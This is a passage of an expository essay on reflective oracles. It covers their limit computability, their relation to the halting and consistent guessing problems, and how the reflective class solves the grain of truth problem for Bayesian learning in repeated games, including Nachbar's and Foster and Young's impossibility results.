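Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracle is limit computable. Their program builds the oracle from finite pieces. We number all possible queries 1, 2, 3 and so on. A *k-partial oracle* gives an answer probability for each of the first k queries, and each probability must be a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. There are 2ᵏ + 1 multiples from 0 to 1, so there are (2ᵏ + 1)ᵏ k-partial oracles, which is 3 for k = 1, 25 for k = 2 and 729 for k = 3.

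The program tests a k-partial oracle by running the machines in its k queries for k steps each. If a machine makes a query to which the partial oracle assigns probability a, it receives 1 with probability a − 1/2ᵏ and 0 with probability 1 − a − 1/2ᵏ, with negative values counted as zero. If it receives neither, makes a query that is not among the first k, or runs out of steps, the run ends without an output. The machine's probabilities of outputting 1 and 0 in this test are lower bounds on its probabilities of doing so with any full oracle whose answer probabilities are within 1/2ᵏ of the partial oracle's.

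The partial oracle is *partially reflective*, and passes the test, if it meets two conditions for each of its queries (M, p):

- If the lower bound on M's chance of outputting 1 is above p, the answer is 1 with certainty.
- If the lower bound on M's chance of outputting 0 is above 1 − p, the answer is 0 with certainty.

For example, suppose k is large enough for the test to include the query (L, 1/2) and for L to finish. If the partial oracle gives this query probability a, L outputs 0 with probability at least a − 1/2ᵏ. If this lower bound is above 1/2, the answer should have been 0 with certainty, so the partial oracle fails. The same argument rules out low values of a. Only 1/2 and its two neighbours on the grid pass, and the neighbours get closer to 1/2 as k grows.

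A (k+1)-partial oracle *extends* a k-partial one if it changes each of the first k answer probabilities by at most 1/2ᵏ⁺¹, which is one step on the finer grid. The extension may give query k + 1 any probability on that grid. If a 1-partial oracle's only answer probability is 1/2, an extension can change it to 1/4, keep it at 1/2 or change it to 3/4. The second query has five possible values, so this partial oracle has 15 extensions.

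The possible extensions form a tree. The search starts with a 1-partial oracle that passes the test, looks for an extension that also passes, and continues one level at a time. When it has tried every extension of a candidate without success, it goes back a level and tries the next candidate there.

The search never runs out of candidates, because the tree has an infinite path. To find one, we take any reflective oracle, which the existence theorem provides, and round its first k answer probabilities to the nearest multiples of 1/2ᵏ, for every k. The lower bounds in the test are correct for the original oracle, so whenever they require a particular answer, the oracle gives it with probability 1, which rounding doesn't change. Every rounded version therefore passes the test. Each one also extends the one before, because two successive roundings of the same number are less than two steps apart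 on the finer grid, and so at most one step apart.

The search also settles at every level. It abandons a candidate only after all lines of extensions from it have ended, so it never abandons one that starts an infinite path. There are three candidates at the first level, so the choice there changes at most twice. Once it stops changing, there are at most 15 candidates at the second level, so the choice there settles too. The same argument applies to each later level. But we can't tell when a level has settled, because a candidate may have extensions for a thousand levels and then run out, so the proof shows only that the oracle is limit computable.

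The settled answers converge to a reflective oracle. From level k onwards, the changes to any answer probability add up to at most 1/2ᵏ, so each answer probability converges. The lower bounds allow for an error of 1/2ᵏ, so they are also correct for the limiting oracle. They rise to the true probabilities as k grows. If M outputs 1 with probability above p, the lower bound is eventually above p too. From then on the test requires the answer 1, so the limiting oracle answers 1. The argument for output 0 is the same.

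This version of the test comes from *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth*. The original definition allowed only half as much error, which is too little to ensure that the lower bounds never fall from one level to the next.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* also extends the result to step oracles for machines with any finite number of outputs. The test must then check that the cutoffs for each machine's actions can add up to 1. Suppose a partial oracle answers 1 about rock at threshold 0.5, paper at 0.4 and scissors at 0.2. The cutoffs must be at least this high, so they would add up to at least 1.1, and the partial oracle fails. It also fails if the lowest thresholds at which it answers 0 add up to less than 1. For each action, the answers must not rise as the threshold increases, and at most one threshold may have a random answer. As the search covers more thresholds, these conditions force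 the cutoffs to add up to exactly 1.

### Why a reflective oracle is not a halting oracle

Asking a reflective oracle about a machine that runs an ordinary program and then outputs 1 is not a reliable way to find out whether the program halts. At threshold 1/2, the oracle must answer 1 if the program halts, but it may also answer 1 if the program, and therefore the machine, runs forever.

A better attempt uses a machine G that halts with probability 1. G runs the program one step at a time and flips a fair coin after each step, continuing on tails and stopping on heads. When it stops, G outputs 1 if the program has halted by then, and otherwise flips another fair coin to choose its output. G therefore outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2 if the program never halts, and with probability 1/2 + 1/2ˢ if the program halts at step s.

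An oracle that always answered correctly whether G's probability is greater than 1/2 would therefore solve the halting problem. A reflective oracle must answer 1 if the program halts. If the program never halts, G's probability is exactly 1/2, and the oracle may answer 0, 1 or at random. This freedom lets the oracle avoid the liar paradox, but it also means that an answer of 1 doesn't show that the program halts.

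Leike and colleagues proved that no other method works with every reflective oracle. Suppose some machine used the oracle to output 1 with probability above 1/2 for programs that halt and below 1/2 for programs that don't. Querying the oracle about this machine at threshold 1/2 would solve the halting problem with certainty. If the oracle were limit computable, a program could use these answers to estimate the oracle's own answer probabilities to within 1/3, which the machine C shows is impossible.

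The proof shows that no limit-computable reflective oracle can be used to solve the halting problem. Some reflective oracles do contain its answers, stored in the cutoffs for a machine that always loops, so none of those oracles is limit computable.

### The consistent guessing problem

In *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, Scott Aaronson defined an easier variant of the halting problem, called the consistent guessing problem. The input is an ordinary program that outputs 1, outputs 0 or runs forever. A solver must return the program's output if there is one, and may return either bit if the program runs forever. No program can solve this problem, because any candidate solver fails on a program that runs that solver on the program's own code and outputs the opposite bit.

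A halting oracle is enough to solve the consistent guessing problem. Jessica Taylor showed in *the consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* (2024) that no program can turn every solver into a halting oracle. Andrew Drucker had already written up a proof, which Taylor found hard to follow.

Taylor's proof is by contradiction. If such a program existed, we could rewrite any machine with a halting oracle to use a solver instead. The new machine would halt with every solver if and only if the original halted. But if a machine halts with every solver, there is a finite proof that it does, and an ordinary program can search for that proof. A halting oracle could then decide whether the search succeeds, and so whether the original machine halts, which diagonalization rules out.

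Finding a reflective oracle is exactly as hard as consistent guessing. If we have the oracle's full table of answer probabilities, we can solve the guessing problem for a program N by estimating the entry for (N, 1/2) to within 1/3. We guess 1 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise, which is correct whenever N halts.

In the other direction, a solver can guide the search for a reflective oracle so that it never has to backtrack. To choose between two candidates, we write a program that explores the extensions of both. It outputs 1 if the second candidate runs out of extensions first and 0 if the first one does. We keep the first candidate if the solver returns 1 and the second if it returns 0. If only one candidate starts an infinite path, the program halts and the solver's answer must select that one. If both do, the program runs forever, but either choice works. If there are more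 than two candidates, we compare them in pairs.

A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that computability theorists already study this level of difficulty under the name *PA degrees*. PA stands for Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and the solvers are just powerful enough to compute a model of those axioms. The commenter also noted that Taylor's result is a special case of the low basis theorem, which says that every infinite computable binary tree has a *low* infinite path. An oracle is low if a halting oracle can decide which machines that use the low oracle will halt. A low oracle can't solve the halting problem, because then a halting oracle could decide which machines that use a halting oracle will halt, which is impossible.

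According to the same commenter, some reflective oracles are low too. We can encode the tree of partial oracles as a binary tree in which each infinite path converges to a reflective oracle, so a low path gives a low oracle. No program could solve the halting problem even with the full table of such an oracle's answer probabilities.

### Which distributions the oracle makes computable

We can also measure an oracle's strength by its reflective class, the set of probability distributions over infinite bit sequences that programs with the oracle can sample from. Here a distribution counts as computable if the probability it assigns to each finite string is estimable.

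*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* proves that every reflective class contains all the computable distributions. A program can sample from a computable distribution one bit at a time, estimating the probability of each bit from the probabilities of the string with and without it. After a string that has probability zero, the program may never output a next bit. The oracle then fills in the missing probabilities, which doesn't change the distribution because the string never occurs.

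Every reflective class also contains distributions that aren't computable. One of them is a dominant mixture: for each member of the class, it gives every string at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that member gives it. If this mixture were computable, a program could build a sequence by repeatedly choosing a next bit to which the mixture gives probability 0.6 or less. The mixture would then give the first n bits a probability of at most 0.6ⁿ, which shrinks to zero. But the distribution that always produces this sequence would be computable and give those bits probability 1, so the mixture would not be dominant.

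Kusum notes that no program with a deterministic oracle, however strong, can compute Solomonoff induction's predictions over the hypotheses that use the same oracle. With a reflective oracle, by contrast, the dominant mixture belongs to the class it predicts.

If the oracle is limit computable, so are all the distributions in its reflective class, but the class doesn't contain every limit-computable distribution. A program with a halting oracle can use the same construction as before to build a sequence that the dominant mixture predicts badly. The distribution that always produces this sequence is limit computable, but the mixture doesn't dominate it, so it can't be in the class.

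Not every reflective oracle is limit computable. Fallenstein and colleagues' theorem on fixing answers in advance implies that every distribution is in the reflective class of some oracle. There are uncountably many distributions, but each class contains only countably many, so there must be uncountably many reflective oracles. Only countably many of them can be limit computable.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* asks whether any distributions besides the computable ones belong to every reflective class. The tree of partial oracles suggests that none do. If a distribution belonged to every class, then for each infinite path in the tree, some program could estimate the distribution from that path. We can go through all programs, each time narrowing the tree to infinite paths on which the current program fails in some particular way. If we could always continue, at least one path would survive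 every step, and no program could estimate the distribution from it, contradicting the assumption. So at some step, the program must succeed on every remaining path. An ordinary program can then compute the distribution by running that program on all the remaining partial oracles, discarding those that run out of extensions, until the estimates agree.

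## The grain of truth problem and its solution

The agents in Fallenstein and colleagues' theorem play a Nash equilibrium because each already has the others' code. Players who meet repeatedly could instead start with guesses about each other and learn from what they see. Long before anyone proposed a reflective oracle, economists asked whether such players reach an equilibrium. In 1993, economists proved that such players do, under a condition that nobody could meet outside toy examples for two decades.

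### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

In an infinitely repeated game, the same players play the same normal-form game in every round. A history is the list of all actions so far, and a strategy gives the probability of each action after each history. Players maximise a discounted sum of their payoffs. With a discount factor of 0.6, for example, a payoff in the next round counts 60% as much as the same payoff now, and a payoff two rounds away counts 36% as much.

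In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) considered players who know their own payoffs and see every action after each round, but don't know each other's strategies. Each player starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the strategies each opponent might be using, and updates it by Bayes' rule. Each player is also Bayes-optimal, meaning that they maximise their expected payoff under their current beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if these beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players actually use, the players eventually predict the course of the game accurately and play approximately as they would in a Nash equilibrium.

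Compatible beliefs never give probability zero to something that has a positive chance of happening. The simplest way to ensure this is to use a prior that contains a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives positive probability to the opponents' actual strategies.

The grain of truth can be tiny. Suppose Bob's strategy is deterministic and Ann gives it a prior probability of 1/1000. Bob's actions always match this strategy, so the probability that Ann's prior assigns to the sequence of his actions so far can never fall below 1/1000. Each time Bob does something that Ann thought at most 50% likely, this probability falls by at least half. Ten such surprises would take it below 1/1000, so Ann can have at most nine in the whole infinite game.

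The theorem's exact conclusion is that for every ε > 0, with probability 1 there is a round after which the players always play "ε-like" some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Play is ε-like an equilibrium if the players' actual strategies and the equilibrium produce similar probability distributions over the rest of the game. Specifically, there must be a set of possible futures to which both distributions give a probability above 1 − ε, and the probability of any event within that set under one distribution must be between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times its probability under the other. The theorem doesn't specify how many rounds it takes to reach this point.

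The players' behaviour approaches an equilibrium, but their strategies might not. Suppose two players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma always cooperate because each expects the other to answer a single defection by defecting forever. Neither ever defects, so neither finds out whether this is true. If both are wrong, their strategies may not be an equilibrium, since a player who knew the truth might prefer to defect. But they act exactly like two players who really would retaliate, and those players' strategies would be an equilibrium if they cared enough about the future.

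### Classes that contain their own best responses

The theorem doesn't show how the players could come to have a grain of truth. A natural approach is to give every strategy in some class positive prior probability, but the players then play Bayes-optimal responses to these beliefs, which may lie outside the class. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains Bayes-optimal responses to beliefs about that class.

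Some solutions are trivial. If the class contains only one strategy for each player, and these form a Nash equilibrium, every player's best response is in the class, but the players have nothing to learn. The class of all strategies also contains every best response, but it is uncountable. A prior can give positive probability to only countably many strategies, so it must give zero probability to almost all of them.

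Kalai and Lehrer's own example of a class that works comes from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose a player's payoffs in each round are as follows, and the discount factor is 0.6:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

Let g₁₀ be the strategy that cooperates until 10 rounds have passed or the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and defects from then on. The class contains a strategy of this kind for every number of rounds, from g₀, which always defects, to g∞, which never defects first.

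Once either player has defected, an opponent from this class will defect forever, so the best response is to defect forever too. Before that, the only decision is when to defect for the first time. Whatever prior the player has, every Bayes-optimal response therefore amounts to cooperating for some number of rounds, or until the opponent defects, and then defecting forever, and all of these strategies are in the class.

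For example, suppose Ann thinks Bob is using g₁₀ with probability q and g∞ otherwise. If she defects in round 10, she gets 5 in that round and 1 in every later round, which is worth 6.5 from round 10 on. If she keeps cooperating until Bob defects, she gets 7.5 against g∞ but only 3.9 against g₁₀. If q is above about 0.28, defecting in round 10 is better, so Ann uses g₉. Otherwise she uses g∞. Leike and colleagues note that two Bayes-optimal players with beliefs of this kind either cooperate forever or eventually both defect forever.

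This example no longer works if we add tit-for-tat to the class. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous action. Against it, a player who always cooperates gets 3 in every round, for a discounted total of 7.5, and no other strategy in the class gets more. But a player who alternates, starting with a defection, gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a discounted total of about 7.81. So if Ann is nearly certain that Bob is playing tit-for-tat, her best response is not in the class.

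We could add Ann's best response to the class, but then the players would have to consider that strategy too, and their best responses could change again. Whatever strategies a player considers, the opponent's best strategy is usually not among them, and adding it makes some other missing strategy the best. The Future of Humanity Institute (2016), a research centre in Oxford, described the problem as this kind of regress when it announced a solution.

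The much larger class of all deterministic computable strategies, which includes tit-for-tat, also fails. Suppose two players of matching pennies care only about the current round and give every strategy in this class positive probability. If both had best responses in the class, each would learn to predict the other and then win nearly every round, which is impossible because every round has a loser. Leike and colleagues observe more generally that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than what it is trying to predict. Theorems by John Nachbar and by Dean Foster and Peyton Young had suggested that no rich class could avoid this difficulty.

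### Exact ties between actions

The solution is the *reflective class*, the set of all strategies that machines with one fixed reflective oracle can compute. It contains every computable strategy, including tit-for-tat. A program can also list its members, whereas any ordinary program that lists all the computable strategies must include some machines that fail to halt after certain histories. Such machines are harmless in the reflective class because the oracle completes each of them into a full strategy.

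To solve the grain of truth problem, the class must contain a best response to any belief that a machine with the oracle can compute. Such a machine can estimate the value of an action, which is the expected discounted payoff from taking it now and acting optimally afterwards. It considers every course the game could take over a limited number of rounds and ignores later rounds. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, rounds after the next 44 carry less than 1% of the total weight. Considering more rounds makes the estimate as precise as we like.

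The player can't always choose an optimal action by estimating the value of both actions and comparing them, because the values may be equal. A program that refines its estimates until one action is clearly better never stops if there is an exact tie. If it stops at some fixed precision, it will sometimes choose an action that is slightly worse. No machine with a reflective oracle has a general way of recognising exact ties.

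The method from one-shot games avoids this problem. The player again makes one query about a comparison machine, which now compares the values of the two actions over the rest of the game. If one action is better by any margin, the oracle must choose it, and in a tie either choice is optimal.

The comparison machine has to output 1 with a probability that depends on the exact difference between the two values, although it can only estimate them. It draws a random number between 0 and 1, one binary digit at a time, and improves its estimates as it goes. Once the estimates are good enough to show whether the random number is below the required probability, it outputs 1 if so and 0 if not. The machine can still finish when the actions tie, because the required probability is then 1/2 and a random number is almost never exactly 1/2.

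Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor stated in 2015 that optimal strategies are computable with the oracle. Leike and colleagues later proved this and pointed out that the resulting strategy may be random, even though a deterministic optimal strategy always exists. A deterministic optimal strategy has to break every tie in a definite way, and machines with the oracle typically can't compute one.

### Players who know each other's strategies

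This result already gives an equilibrium for players who know each other's strategies. Each player's program takes the code of the game and of the other players' strategies, writes a program that responds optimally to them, and runs it. The other players' strategies come from programs of the same kind, so the definition is circular. The recursion theorem allows this, as in one-shot games, and all the programs halt because each queries the oracle about the others instead of running them. Since each program responds optimally to the others, the players are in a Nash equilibrium.

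Leike and colleagues show that this equilibrium is also *subgame perfect*, meaning that every player would act optimally after any history, including histories that never occur. Ordinary Nash equilibria can rely on empty threats. Suppose Ann and Bob have $3 each, and Ann decides whether to give Bob $1. Bob then decides whether to burn all the money. If Bob's strategy is to burn it unless Ann pays, Ann's best response is to pay, and the two are in a Nash equilibrium because Bob never has to burn the money. But if Ann refused, burning it would cost Bob $3. The program that chooses Bob's actions compares the values of those actions after every history, so it would keep the money, and Ann can safely refuse to pay.

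The theorem is not limited to repeated games. It allows any finite number of players, rules that change from round to round, and players who each see only part of what happens. For computable games, the strategies are also limit computable if the players use a suitable oracle. But as in the one-shot theorem, the players have each other's code from the start, so they have nothing to learn.

### A mixture that belongs to its own class

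Players who must learn need beliefs that cover the whole reflective class. We can number the strategies in the class π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, and give them positive weights w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on. Write πₖ(h) for the probability that strategy πₖ takes the actions its player took in history h, given what the other players did. Bayes' rule then predicts that the player's next action will be *a* with probability

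(w₁π₁(ha) + w₂π₂(ha) + …) / (w₁π₁(h) + w₂π₂(h) + …),

where *ha* is the history h followed by the action *a*.

This prediction is itself a strategy, since it gives a probability for each action after each history. If it belongs to the reflective class, a player can use the oracle to compute a best response to it. When a program can estimate the weights and they add up to 1, a machine can calculate the prediction directly, so the prediction is in the class. For example, once the machine has included strategies with a total weight of 0.999, the others can add at most 0.001 to either sum.

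The weights used in Solomonoff induction, which favour short programs, are less convenient. A program can only approximate them from below, and they add up to less than 1, so it can't calculate how much the strategies it hasn't yet included might contribute. As in Solomonoff induction, the approximations of the ratio can therefore rise and fall. To output an action with a given probability, a machine needs approximations of that probability that never fall, because it can't take back an output if the estimate later drops.

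Wyeth and colleagues solve this in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* with a program called Q, which replaces the sum in the denominator. Let ζ be the strategy that the oracle produces by completing Q. After history h, Q outputs action *a* with probability

(w₁π₁(ha) + w₂π₂(ha) + …) / ζ(h).

Q therefore divides by ζ(h), the completed probability of its own past outputs. It can obtain its own code by the recursion theorem, and it can estimate ζ(h) to any precision by binary search, querying the oracle about Q's output after each shorter history. Since the numerator can still be approximated from below, Q can approximate the ratio with values that never decrease.

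For a small example, suppose that there are only two strategies, "always heads" with weight 0.5 and "always tails" with weight 0.25. The last two columns show one way in which the oracle could share out the probability that Q never halts:

| History | Q outputs heads | Q outputs tails | Q never halts | ζ plays heads | ζ plays tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
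| Heads | 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Heads, heads | 0.5/0.54 ≈ 0.93 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The probability that ζ gives to a run of heads falls from 0.6 to 0.54 to about 0.51 as the run gets longer. It can never fall below 0.5, the weight of "always heads", so the probability that ζ gives to the next action being heads must approach 1.

The same thing happens for every strategy in the class. Completion never lowers the probability of an output, so ζ plays *a* after h with at least the probability that Q outputs it. Multiplying both by ζ(h) gives

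ζ(ha) ≥ w₁π₁(ha) + w₂π₂(ha) + … ≥ wₖπₖ(ha)

for every k. This makes ζ a dominant mixture, and it belongs to the class because it is the completion of a machine with the oracle. (In game theory, a dominant strategy is one that is best whatever the other players do. ζ is not dominant in that sense.)

The first inequality also ensures that Q's output probabilities never add up to more than 1, because the numerators for all actions sum to at most ζ(h). The denominator is never zero, since the real class contains a strategy that plays every action with positive probability after every history.

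### Meeting Kalai and Lehrer's conditions

Suppose Ann and Bob know the game they are playing, and each uses ζ to predict the other. Ann's beliefs about Bob are then a strategy in the reflective class, so the class contains a best response to them, which Ann plays. Bob does the same. Because ζ is dominant, Ann assigns every possible course of Bob's play at least a fixed fraction of its true probability, and Bob does the same for Ann's play. Both players are Bayes-optimal and have compatible beliefs, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies, and they eventually play ε-like an ε-Nash equilibrium. With more players, each uses ζ separately for every opponent.

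Ann doesn't have to know what Bob wants, or even that Bob is rational. The class includes tit-for-tat, strategies that make mistakes and strategies that ignore their opponent, and Ann learns to predict Bob's behaviour whichever one Bob uses. The result that the two approach an equilibrium requires Bob to be Bayes-optimal too. Ann and Bob also need the same reflective oracle, since ζ covers only strategies computed with the oracle that defines it.

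### What the 2016 paper left out

Leike and colleagues announced a solution to the grain of truth problem in 2016. Their agents have beliefs over a class of environments instead of strategies. An environment is everything outside the agent, including the rules of the game and all the other players. They built a dominant mixture of environments, using the same device of dividing by a completed probability, and proved that an agent with the oracle can compute a best response to it. Since an environment can contain other agents of this kind, each agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth about the others. They left the proofs about multiple agents to Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

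For repeated games, the 2016 paper says only that Kalai and Lehrer's result "immediately implies" convergence. But their theorem applies to players who know their payoffs and have a separate belief about each opponent's strategy. A mixture of environments doesn't separate the opponents from each other or from the rules. It also gives some probability to environments in which payoffs don't follow the rules of the game.

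Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the 2016 paper's three authors, credit that paper as the first to solve the grain of truth problem. But they say it did not formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's version entirely correctly, because it focused on games that the agents don't know. Convergence in those games required Thompson sampling, a method of exploring, instead of Kalai and Lehrer's Bayesian strategies. They also note that the 2016 paper never explicitly constructed the class of strategies. Their own paper supplies that class, the program Q and a check of the theorem's conditions. It also corrects the 2016 paper's claim that every agent has to know that the others are Bayesian.

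The gap mattered less for the 2016 paper's main result on Thompson sampling in unknown games, because that result doesn't use Kalai and Lehrer's theorem.

### Repeated matching pennies

Suppose Even and Odd play matching pennies in every round, with a payoff of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. Both know the rules and use ζ to predict each other. Their discount factor is 0.1, so the current round has 90% of the total weight. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* notes that players who discount the future this strongly end up playing roughly the single-round equilibrium, in which both choose heads half the time.

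We can work out how close they must come. Suppose in some ε-Nash equilibrium Odd is about to play heads with probability 1/2 + d. Even could play heads now and flip a fair coin in every later round, which would be worth 1/2 + 0.9d on average. Even can't gain more than ε by changing strategy in an ε-Nash equilibrium, so Even must expect at least 1/2 + 0.9d − ε. Odd could get 1/2 by always flipping a fair coin, so Odd must expect at least 1/2 − ε. The two payoffs add up to 1, so 0.9d can be at most 2ε.

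With ε = 0.01, d is at most about 0.022. The same argument limits how far Odd can lean towards tails, and how far Even can lean either way. The players' actual behaviour only has to be ε-like such an equilibrium, which widens the range slightly. From some round on, each player plays heads with a probability between 46% and 54%, and smaller values of ε bring this range as close to 50% as we like. More patient players' probabilities also approach 50% as ε shrinks, but a given ε allows them larger deviations in a single round. With a discount factor of 0.99, ε must be about 0.0001 to give a similar range.

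Bayesian reasoning does not require the players to randomise. A Bayesian who has seen an opponent play rock most of the time should answer with paper. If Even thinks heads is even slightly more likely to win, Even plays heads with certainty. But then the probability of playing heads is outside the range of 46% to 54%, so from some round on, both players must find heads and tails *exactly* equal in value in every round. This is possible because ζ covers many machines that sometimes fail to halt, and the oracle can complete them in a way that balances the two actions exactly.

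Even could break these ties by always playing heads, and would expect to do just as well. But this strategy requires recognising exact ties, which machines with the oracle can't do in general, so it might not be in the reflective class. If it isn't, Odd's beliefs may contain no grain of truth about it, and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem no longer guarantees that Odd will learn to predict Even. Within the class, the players leave ties to the oracle, and its random answers produce the equilibrium.

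## Impossibility theorems, unknown games and the limits of convergence

Several theorems from economics seem to rule out any large class of strategies that contains best responses to beliefs about itself. The reflective class is such a class, so each theorem must assume something that does not hold for it. These assumptions show where the convergence result applies.

### Nachbar's theorem

Suppose Even and Odd play matching pennies repeatedly, and each thinks the other either flips a fair coin every time, always plays heads or always plays tails. Both give all three strategies positive probability, so they would soon learn to predict an opponent who used any of them. But as Nachbar points out in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1996), none of the three is a best response to these beliefs, because a best response must use what the player learns.

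One best response for Even is to pick a side in the first round and then copy Odd's first choice forever. Odd can similarly play the opposite of Even's first choice forever. If both start with heads, Even plays heads and Odd plays tails in every later round, so Odd wins all of those rounds. Once Even has seen Odd play both sides, Even rules out the two constant strategies and is certain that Odd is flipping a coin. The published version of 1997 proves that in many repeated games, as in this one, each player chooses a strategy that the other was certain would not occur, under a broad condition on beliefs.

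Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, which appeared in a journal in 2005, gives a more general theorem. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* sums it up as a clash between four conditions on a class of strategies:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Learnability | Players learn to predict an opponent who uses any strategy in the class |
| Caution and symmetry | If a strategy is in the class, so are simple variations on it, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped, for both players |
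| Purity | Every randomising strategy in the class has a deterministic companion there, which takes only actions that the original takes with probability above some fixed minimum |
| Consistency | For every ε > 0, the class contains a strategy within ε of a best response to each player's beliefs |

If the players are impatient enough, no class meets all four conditions in any game where neither player has an action that is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the opponent does. For players of any patience, the theorem covers games in which the most each player can guarantee with a single action is less than the lowest payoff the opponent can hold them to with a mixed strategy. In matching pennies, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, these payoffs are 0 and 1/2. Rock-paper-scissors, Ann and Bob's choice between a film and a concert, and many coordination games also qualify. The Prisoner's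 Dilemma does not, so the theorem doesn't conflict with Kalai and Lehrer's small class of strategies for that game.

Matching pennies shows why the conditions clash. For any deterministic strategy s in Even's class, caution and symmetry guarantee that Odd's class contains a strategy that always plays the opposite of s. Nachbar calls this strategy the "evil twin" of s. If Even used s against its evil twin, Even would lose every round and, by learnability, would come to predict these losses. Flipping a coin would win half the time, so s would no longer be optimal given Even's beliefs. A best response must stay optimal after every history that the player thought possible, so s was never a best response.

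Randomising does not help if the class satisfies purity. A player who randomises optimally must be indifferent among the actions they mix, so a deterministic strategy that takes only those actions is also optimal. Purity guarantees that the class contains such a strategy, but no deterministic strategy in the class is optimal, so no randomised one is either. The argument extends to nearly optimal strategies because purity sets a fixed minimum on how likely the original strategy must be to take each action the deterministic one uses. If that minimum is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the deterministic strategy's total discounted loss is at most 100 times that of the original.

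Purity seems like a mild requirement because a randomising strategy is usually more complicated than some deterministic strategy that imitates it. Nachbar shows that classes defined by a limit on complexity meet both purity and the condition of caution and symmetry. Examples include the class of strategies that remember only the last few rounds and the class of strategies that coin-flipping programs can carry out.

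*The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) weakens the learnability condition instead. Players need to be able to predict only optimal play, not every strategy in the class. Norman shows that this weaker condition is enough for convergence to a Nash equilibrium and is consistent in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games.

### Why the reflective class is not pure

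The reflective class meets three of the conditions. The dominant mixture ζ makes it learnable, a program can rename the actions of another program's strategy, and the class contains a best response to ζ. Nachbar's theorem therefore implies that the class violates purity, and Wyeth and colleagues describe a strategy that shows this directly.

Suppose M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on are all the machines that can use the oracle. In round t, a contrarian player asks the oracle whether Mₜ would play heads with probability above 1/2 given the history so far, then plays the opposite of the answer. A program can do this with one query per round, so the contrarian strategy is in the reflective class.

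Any deterministic strategy in the class is computed by some machine on the list, say M₅₀. In round 50, the oracle's answer about M₅₀ is certain, so the contrarian plays the other action with certainty. The deterministic strategy then takes an action to which the contrarian gives probability zero, so it can't be the contrarian's companion. Every deterministic strategy in the class fails this way in some round, so none of them is a companion to the contrarian.

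The contrarian's own machine is also on the list. When its turn comes, the contrarian behaves like the liar machine L and plays each side half the time.

If an ordinary coin-flipping program always halts and chooses between two actions, a deterministic program can estimate the probability of each action to within 0.05 and choose the one with the higher estimate. The original program takes that action with probability at least 0.45. But a program with a reflective oracle has to use the oracle's random answers to estimate another machine's probabilities. If the true probability is 1/2, the estimate may be slightly above 1/2 on one run and slightly below it on the next, so a program that chooses the likelier action may itself be random.

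Nachbar's argument also shows that, in matching pennies, players who use best responses from the reflective class must randomise between tied actions after at least some histories. There is always a best response to ζ that breaks every tie in favour of heads and never randomises, but it lies outside the class. If it were in the class, its evil twin would be too, and Even would learn to expect to lose every round, so the strategy would not be a best response.

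### Payoffs drawn at random

In 2001, Foster and Young raised a different objection in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*. In their example, two people, A and B, play matching pennies every day. B buys A an ice cream cone if both choose heads and a milk shake if both choose tails. If they don't match, A buys B either a coke or a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes each prize.

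Suppose that after ten days B expects A to play heads with probability 0.127. B has a reason to randomise only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected value for B, which requires B's payoffs to satisfy an exact equation. There are about a million possible histories of ten rounds, and each leads B to one forecast and so to one such equation. If B's payoffs were drawn at random from a continuous range before the game began, the probability that they satisfy any of these equations is zero. The same is true on every other day and for A, so the probability that impatient players ever randomise is zero.

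Like the two deterministic programs in matching pennies, players who don't randomise can't both predict each other, so at least one of them must make a bad forecast in every round. This argument requires that the players' forecasts don't depend on tastes they can't observe.

Foster and Young's theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium gives each action positive probability. Before play begins, a small independent random number is added to each payoff. The players may have any degree of patience and use any learning rule, Bayesian or not. If the random numbers come from a narrow enough range, then for almost all payoffs, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other and play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium.

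Patient players are harder to analyse, because an action can also affect later rounds. Foster and Young show that if both players predicted well, neither could expect to gain much from the other. Each would therefore have to keep randomising for any number of rounds in a row, since the opponent could exploit a player who did not. Over a long enough run, the difference in value between always playing heads and always playing tails rises steadily with the payoffs from heads. At most one level of those payoffs makes the two values equal, and a random draw has zero probability of landing on it.

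The theorem concerns what the players can predict, not what an outside observer would see. Under some simple learning rules, each side of the penny comes up in the long run about as often as it would in equilibrium, even though neither player ever randomises.

### Does the countable class answer the objection?

Wyeth and colleagues give two replies. The first is that payoffs in the reflective class can't vary by arbitrary real numbers, because the class is countable and each of its members has positive prior probability. The second is that Foster and Young's argument about ties can't work within the class, because the oracle can adjust ζ to make two actions exactly equal in value.

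The first reply removes the contradiction, but the model still does not cover the case the objection raises. There are only countably many machines, so if a payoff is drawn at random from a continuous range, it is almost certain that no machine with the oracle can estimate it to arbitrary precision. A player with such a payoff may have no best response in the class, in which case Kalai and Lehrer's theorem does not apply.

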